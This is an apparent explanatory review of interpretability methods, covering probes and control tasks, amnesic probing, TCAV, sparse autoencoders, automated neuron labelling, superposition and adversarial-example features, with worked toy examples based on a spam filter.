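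*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task. In that task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of the real task, so the difference in accuracy between the two tasks is hard to interpret.

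Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents these tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to predict whether copying an internal state from the model's written reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores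 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### Removing the concept

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, an early layer of S might encode the language of an email even if no later layer uses it. A probe could then identify the language perfectly, although the language would have no effect on the label.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted concepts from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, to test whether it used them. They trained a linear probe for a concept, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's final activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its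 performance after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Concept | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
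| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Before any information was removed, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent, which was high because the word it had to predict was visible in the text. Probes could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. When the researchers hid the word, the deletion lowered accuracy only from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since the deletion affected only the last layer.

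Across the six concepts tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the concept hurt BERT's performance. Six concepts are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The result for phrases is more useful, because one case is enough to prove that a concept can be decoded at a point where the model doesn't rely on it.

The large drops in the table are harder to interpret. To delete grammatical relations, the researchers removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the concepts. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three, so the method gave no evidence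 that BERT used those two concepts.

They then tried two more precise methods that remove only one direction per label. Deleting grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent with one method and to 86.8 with the other, while random removal made almost no difference. So BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 87. They could not repeat the test on phrases because the data were unavailable, but the original result for phrases is less open to the same criticism because that removal took out only 36 directions.

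*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. In activation patching, a common intervention, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", records an activation, and inserts it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the activation affects which country's capital the model names. The test does not detect information the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

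### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors, combines a probe with a measurement of the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" output, a researcher

1. collects images of striped things and a set of random images;
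2. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer;
3. takes the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images;
4. calculates, for each zebra image x, the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the network's zebra score as a function of them;
5. reports the share of zebra images for which S(x) is above zero.

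The sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations start to move in the "striped" direction.

Suppose a layer of the spam filter has two units, and the vector for "urgent tone" is (0.6, 0.8). Five spam emails have these gradients:

| Email | Gradient of the spam score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
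| E | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means a small step towards "urgent" would raise the spam score of four of the five emails. It doesn't mean that urgency accounts for 80 per cent of the decision, because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8. If the filter computes the spam score by adding up the layer's activations with fixed weights, every email has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

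A set of random images also produces a vector, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer they discarded "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

Concepts with little influence remain a problem, because a tiny change in v can turn a sensitivity of 0.01 into −0.01 and reverse that input's vote. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that as researchers add random examples, the variance of TCAV scores often falls at first and then levels off, even though the vectors keep getting more stable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α sets how sharply the vote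 changes around zero. With α = 1, the five emails contribute 0.98, 0.96, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.31, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.68. One of the paper's recommended values of α makes each vote the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, which measures confidence that the influence is positive rather than how strong it is.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check its results. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns.

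A model that grades diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the model's "mild" output was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease, which gave them a specific fault to investigate.

A TCAV score is therefore better evidence that a network uses a concept than a probe's accuracy is. But like the gradients in the section on local methods, it only describes the effects of small changes. A score of 1 for stripes doesn't establish that the network would stop recognising a zebra without them.

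### How the examples define the concept

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, so the vector might represent "orange" rather than "basketball".

An unrelated feature shared by the concept examples can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one unit in S is active for an urgent tone and another for links, and that the spam score falls by 0.5 with the first and rises by 2 with the second. A simple way to get a concept vector is to take the average activations of the urgent examples and subtract those of the non-urgent ones. If all the urgent examples contain links and none of the others do, the vector is (1, 1). The sensitivity is then −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for every email, and "urgent tone" gets a TCAV score of 1. If half the emails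 in each set contain links, the vector is (1, 0), the sensitivity is −0.5 and the score is 0. Retraining the concept vector with new random emails would not reveal the mistake if links are rare in ordinary mail.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement and show that it made the results of a published use of TCAV on skin cancer impossible to interpret. They also show that a vector can represent "stripes on the left of the image" instead of stripes in general, and that vectors for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether vectors for related concepts are related as expected.

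Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much explanations depend on the choice of examples. They explained a network that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and ice-hockey arenas, using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. When they applied Network Dissection to 123 units, 60 got very different names depending on which collection was used. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

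For TCAV, they compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only 0.078, although the vectors could identify their concepts reasonably well. This is possible because a network can store the same information more than once. If two units are both active exactly when a chair is present, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect chairs perfectly. If later layers use only the first unit, the output is sensitive only to the first vector.

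Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, one method explained "bathroom" using "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, but classifiers detected all five less reliably than bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet. However, the comparison is uneven because the bathroom classifier was a whole network trained for that task, while the concept classifiers were linear and used activations from a network trained on other images.

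They recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. This makes a name less likely to reflect a quirk of the chosen examples, but links and urgency may also occur together in the training data.

### Benchmarks for concept methods

To test whether a method has identified the right concept, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of images of simple shapes. They control each shape's colour, size, texture and position, and decide which combinations define each class. They can therefore make two concepts occur together during training and check whether a method confuses them.

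*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used Elements and two sets of photographs to test concept bottleneck models built on already trained networks. The researchers compared each concept's direction with a reference direction learned from the true concept labels. When they replaced the concepts with random directions, the models classified images about as well as before. A large enough set of random directions preserves most of the information in the activations, so a classifier can do well with them regardless of their names. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right.

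For medical images, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) compares explanations from two systems, one that outlines regions and one that links images with text. Its measure of "faithfulness" is a correlation with each system's behaviour, which is closer to fidelity. The outlining system did better on lesions in several datasets, while the image-text system was more consistent on blood vessels. The researchers conclude that users should check each concept separately, because good results for one do not carry over to others.

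### Concepts missing from the list

All these procedures require someone to choose the concepts in advance. Suppose a unit in S is active for exactly the emails that contain an invoice number, but the researcher's list only includes "urgent tone", "greeting" and "request for payment". Of 100 emails with invoice numbers, 60 request payment, and so do 80 other emails. The overlap score for "request for payment" is 60 / 180, or 0.33, well above Network Dissection's threshold. The researcher would label the unit "request for payment", and nothing in the results would show that it responds to invoice numbers. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a unit will score poorly if the concept it matches is missing from their dataset.

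A researcher can sometimes tell that a list of concepts is incomplete by fitting a surrogate that predicts the model's outputs from all of them. If the surrogate's fidelity is low, either a concept is missing or the model combines the listed concepts in a way the surrogate can't express. The test doesn't identify any missing concept.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts in the images themselves, so nobody has to list them in advance. ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into patches of several sizes, passes each patch through the network, and groups patches with similar activations. It discards patches that fit poorly and calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group. For "basketball", the most important group showed players' jerseys rather than the ball, which someone testing only "ball"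 and "hoop" would have missed. The researchers looked at 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48.

ACE can find only concepts that fit inside a patch, so it would miss the spacing between objects or an overall tint. It also returns groups of pictures without names. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe such groups in one word, and on average 56 per cent gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A photograph of someone from behind shows a person but not a face, so a researcher would have to run the network on such photographs to find out which of those two names fits better.

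## Naming the features found inside a model

ACE finds groups of similar image patches, and people then name them. In a similar approach to language models, researchers collect the text that activates a unit inside the network and have a second language model describe what the text has in common. Nobody has to list concepts beforehand, so a unit can get a label that no researcher thought of, such as "invoice numbers".

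Neurons are the obvious units to start with. Each layer of a language model contains a block called the MLP, in which thousands of neurons each compute one number, called an activation. An active neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer.

### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

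Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as units for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In one image network, for example, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activations. Suppose a layer of the spam filter S has two neurons and represents three properties of an email:

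| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 1 | 0 |
| Urgent tone | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Foreign language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons respond to more than one property, so neither has a simple name. But each property has a different pair of numbers, so later layers can still distinguish them. An urgent email with an invoice number gives the sum of the first two rows, (0.5, 0.87), which matches no single property. An email with all three properties gives (0, 0), the same as an email with none. The arrangement therefore works only if few of the properties occur together.

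### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover such patterns from the activations alone. It has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of feature activations z, none of them negative. The decoder then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, to get a reconstruction â = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

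‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over millions of examples. The first term is the reconstruction error, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, stops the encoder from inventing features that do not preserve the original activations. The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Every direction has length 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

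An email that contains only an invoice number shows why the penalty matters. Its activations are (1, 0), which the decoder can produce with the "invoice number" feature at 1. But the three directions in the table add up to zero, so it can also produce (1, 0) with "invoice number" at 2 and the other two features at 1 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total activation is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the correct one has the lower penalty.

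The penalty also causes some reconstruction error. If λ is 0.2, the best activation for the invoice feature is 0.9 rather than 1. The reconstruction error is then 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19, compared with 0.2 for a perfect reconstruction. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

To test how much reconstruction errors affect a language model, researchers can replace a layer's activations with their reconstruction and let the model continue running. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that with the best sparse autoencoders of the time, this usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and the researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve to extrapolate from is hard to find. Even if the estimate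 is off, whatever the reconstruction leaves out has no feature to label.

### How a feature gets its label

The usual labelling procedure is the same for neurons and for features from a sparse autoencoder. A researcher

1. runs the language model on a large body of text and records the unit's activation at every token;
2. collects the passages with the highest activations;
3. asks a second language model to describe what these passages have in common;
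4. tests the description on other passages.

Detection is one of two common tests of a label. A judge, usually also a language model, sees the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out the ones that it thinks activate the unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not. For sparse autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on a small language model, the average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and only a quarter above 0.8.

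In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly each token activates the unit. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the label. Choi and colleagues used this test in 2024 to label the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 20 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that gave the best predictions.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

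Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic. Its weaker activations occur on stories of other voyages, and on steam engines and other technology of the era. Suppose 1,000 passages activate such a neuron, in these proportions:

| Subject | Passages | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 100 | 8 |
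| Other voyages | 300 | 2 |
| Steam engines and similar technology | 600 | 1 |

A language model that sees only the 20 strongest passages will write the label "the Titanic". If the researcher tests this label on the 100 strongest passages and 100 inactive ones, it gets a perfect detection score. But a random sample of 100 active passages will contain only about ten on the Titanic. A judge who applies the label correctly will accept those ten and reject both the other 90 and the 100 inactive passages. The judge is then right on 110 of the 200 passages, a score of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

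The label "ships, voyages and steam-age technology" would score 1.0 on the same sample, but "the Titanic" scores higher in simulation. If the simulator predicts one fixed value wherever a label applies and zero elsewhere, its predictions correlate with the real activations at 0.91 for "the Titanic" and 0.57 for the broader label. The narrow label does better in simulation because it identifies the few very strong activations, while detection counts a weak activation as much as a strong one.

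A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which passages the researcher tested and whether the strength of the activations counted toward it. Which label is better depends on its use. "The Titanic" describes what the neuron responds to most, but a reader would need the broader label to understand why the neuron is active on a page about locomotives.

### Different features from different training runs

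Even a perfect label describes only its own unit. That unit may be a neuron, which is part of the language model itself, or a sparse autoencoder feature, which comes from a second training process. Researchers have therefore asked whether repeating that second process would produce the same features.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. The order of the features in each autoencoder is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoders as when they compared decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

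On Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two runs with about 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared features were interpretable. One, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865, even though its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Shared features scored higher on average. But a high score does not prove that the language model learned the feature, because sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in networks with random weights.

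Sparse autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent across runs than TopK ones. Earlier studies of that older design, which used smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, had found more than 90 per cent of features in both runs. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This makes it hard to prove that a model lacks some feature, such as one for deception, because a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

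### Split and absorbed features

The size of the dictionary also affects how specific the features are. A small sparse autoencoder may have one feature for invoices where a larger one has several, such as one for invoices in English and another for invoices in German, which researchers call splitting. People also sort the same things into broad and narrow categories, so splitting is not necessarily an error. But it means that the number of features depends partly on how many the researcher allowed.

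Absorption is a worse problem because it makes labels false. Paulo and Belrose describe a case from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a sparse autoencoder has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general feature may stay inactive.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" by two directions at right angles, and the word "lion" activates each with strength 1. Two separate features would then have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce the model's activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower, so training favours a "lion" feature that includes information about the first letter.

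The other feature remains active on "large", "letter" and "lemon", so the passages that activate it most strongly still suggest the label "starts with L". Detection would probably not expose the mistake, because few of 100 random passages where the feature is inactive contain "lion". A user who relied on the feature to find every word starting with L would unknowingly miss "lion".

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two concepts always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The same problem made "urgent tone" and links impossible to distinguish in the examples for a concept vector. Here, though, nobody chose the examples, and the problem is likely to go unnoticed.

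Absorption probably does not explain most of the disagreement between runs. It tends to get worse when fewer features are active at once and when training lasts longer, but both changes made Paulo and Belrose's runs agree more.

### Do the features help with practical tasks?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's features against. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether the autoencoder's features help with something measurable. They reasoned that if a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, its features should make probes easier to train, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

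They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. For each task, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on them. They also applied five standard methods to the original activations.

The researchers imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They asked whether that person would do better with sparse autoencoder probes among the options. They chose this test because comparing the best of many sparse autoencoder probes with the standard methods would have favoured whichever side had more attempts.

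With plenty of balanced data, a person who had the option of using a sparse autoencoder probe would choose it for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without the option. The option also brought no average improvement when training examples were few or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, sparse autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary linear probes when some training labels were wrong, and did worse when the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language.

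Part of the poor result on changed text came from irrelevant features. In a task that asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", one of the selected features had a label about materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels seemed, and keeping only the top one improved the probe. The labels were useful here, although the features had not given the probe an advantage.

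Some researchers reply that this is the wrong use for sparse autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues. A linear probe has an advantage when someone already has labelled examples, because it can use any direction in the activations, but it cannot suggest a concept that nobody has labelled.

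The reply is reasonable, but Kantamneni and colleagues also tried tasks closer to discovery, such as finding misleading patterns and faulty labels in a dataset. Sparse autoencoders looked promising there, but simpler methods later achieved similar results. Nanda, who had guessed in 2024 that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors, co-wrote the paper. The results do not rule out that sparse autoencoders help with other tasks.

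### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether researchers need a second network to find interpretable units inside a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on a grammatical task. Given "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers scored each unit's effect on this difference, kept the highest-scoring units, and set the rest to their average activation.

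About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, so the task required no more neurons than features. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output, where each number mixes all the block's neurons. Measuring the neurons directly made the required set about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring their effects closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

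Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, since they are part of the model. But researchers may not understand the neurons even when only a few are needed. On a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In this account, when a network runs out of neurons, each neuron mostly comes to cover a broader category, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car, and does not combine unrelated concepts. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model developed in China, examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main function,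 another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then. Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron has one function if only strong activations count, but several related functions if weak ones are included.

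In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak neuron activations matter to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised MLP blocks, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports labelling neurons by their strong activations, at least for typical text, although an average over all text can hide rare cases in which weak activations matter.

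In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. Larger models may therefore be harder to read in full even if each of their neurons is clear. The reply did not test the claim that 90 per cent of neuron halves have one main job.

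The findings also apply only to MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the individual numbers have no special role. To interpret the residual stream, researchers still need to find meaningful directions in it with sparse autoencoders, probes or some other method.

### Naming a clean neuron

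If neurons are usable units, researchers can translate a model into human concepts without starting from a dictionary of features that may change from one training run to the next. Two researchers can study the same neuron and argue about its name. They still have to decide whether the name should describe the text that activates the neuron or its effect on the model's output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who looked only at the inputs, and not at the name the neuron promotes, might call it a mixture of two unrelated subjects. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of the neuron's activations does not mention John.

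Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a linear map that turns the numbers in a middle layer into words, to find what neurons contribute. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the same contribution can be useful in unrelated texts. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements at some positions distort the average.

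Changing a neuron's activation tests more directly whether a name describes the neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues did this with a neuron automatically labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By changing its activation, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about capitals. "Helps to name a capital" therefore better describes what the neuron does on these questions, while the original label describes the context in which it does this.

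Tigges and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly than most. Given a label, a judge could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the inactive passages were random text and therefore easy to reject. They also switched neurons off and then replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the labels. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Finally, they used the labels to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label can pass this last test and still miss weaker activations, as the label "the Titanic" would.

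These tests also depend on the text researchers choose. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one purpose of studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen before. A label that works on ordinary web pages may not describe what a neuron does in such situations.

In practice, neurons have so far had much the same weakness as sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they needed no training of their own.

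Some neurons are hard to name even when it is clear how they developed. Cammarata followed one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense after the last, but neither "the letters iy" nor "home improvement" describes everything the neuron detects.

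## When no human word fits a model's concept

The neuron that detects both "diy" and "do it yourself" is hard to name, but a reader can see what the two phrases have in common. Translation is hardest when a model relies on a regularity for which people have no term. For example, the spam filter's principal component does not correlate with anything people say about emails.

### Two overlapping sets of concepts

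*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes the problem with a diagram that Been Kim, the lead researcher behind TCAV, published in 2022. Two overlapping circles represent the concepts people have (H) and the concepts a machine has (M). The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains the concepts only the machine has.

A researcher who tests a network for a list of human concepts can find only concepts that the network shares with humans, though there may be many of these. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The usual example from M − H, the concepts that a model has and humans lack, is move 37 in the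 second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Nobody has yet worked out what general idea lay behind the move, if there was one.

People can still point to a concept that has no name, learn to use it, or state what it is, but these are separate abilities. Suppose S marks an email as spam when the nameless component exceeds 0.7. A researcher can point to the pattern exactly by writing down the component's formula. Alice can use it if, after studying examples, she can predict which new emails will score above 0.7. To state it, someone would need a description that lets a person who has seen no examples make the same predictions. People often use patterns they can't state, as native speakers do with much of their grammar.

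### Patterns in images that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model get it wrong. In a well-known case, a network recognised a panda in a picture but labelled the altered version a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the networks were picking up patterns that really do predict the label, though many researchers had seen such errors as flaws in the networks.

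They define a pattern as a function f that gives each image x a score, scaled to have an average of zero. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the pattern is useful when

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that its score tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the score still tends to match the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. A pattern can be useful without being robust.

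Suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a faint checkerboard shifts each pixel by 0.01, one way in cat pictures and the opposite way in dog pictures. If each pixel's brightness also varies independently by about 0.3, nobody could see the checkerboard. But averaging over all the pixels reduces that variation to 0.003, so a network could tell cats from dogs more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An adversary could reverse the pattern by shifting every pixel by 0.02, and the picture would look the same to a person.

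To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random label for each picture and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network gave that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these labels, and it classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. The labels had almost nothing to do with what people could see in the training pictures, so the new network must have learned from the alterations.

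Wallace objected in 2019 that the second network's labels came from a first network trained on correct labels, so knowledge could have passed from the first to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the second network could have gained that knowledge only through patterns people can't see.

Later papers narrow the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are real features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which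 are blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial examples have other causes.

### Real properties or artefacts

A pattern that reliably predicts the label "cat" may still not be a property of cats. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, points out that a pattern may be an artefact, a regular effect of the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than a real property or random noise. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn itself doesn't change. Listeners will draw a false conclusion about the horn unless they understand the effect, in which case they can use it to estimate the train's speed.

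Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different parameters and training data, which is hard to explain if the patterns in them are noise. The patterns could still be artefacts, because networks of similar design may share these, just as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. Buckner therefore recommends analysing the same data with methods of very different designs, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

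People's inability to see a pattern is weak evidence that it isn't real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people miss. Buckner also draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why scientists study whether emeralds are green and not whether they are "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. All emeralds observed so far fit both descriptions. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a roughly reliable sense of which things are alike, because their ancestors depended on it. Patterns that only networks detect have no such support. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace intuitive similarity with whatever categories worked best, and some of those might have no everyday name.

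### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

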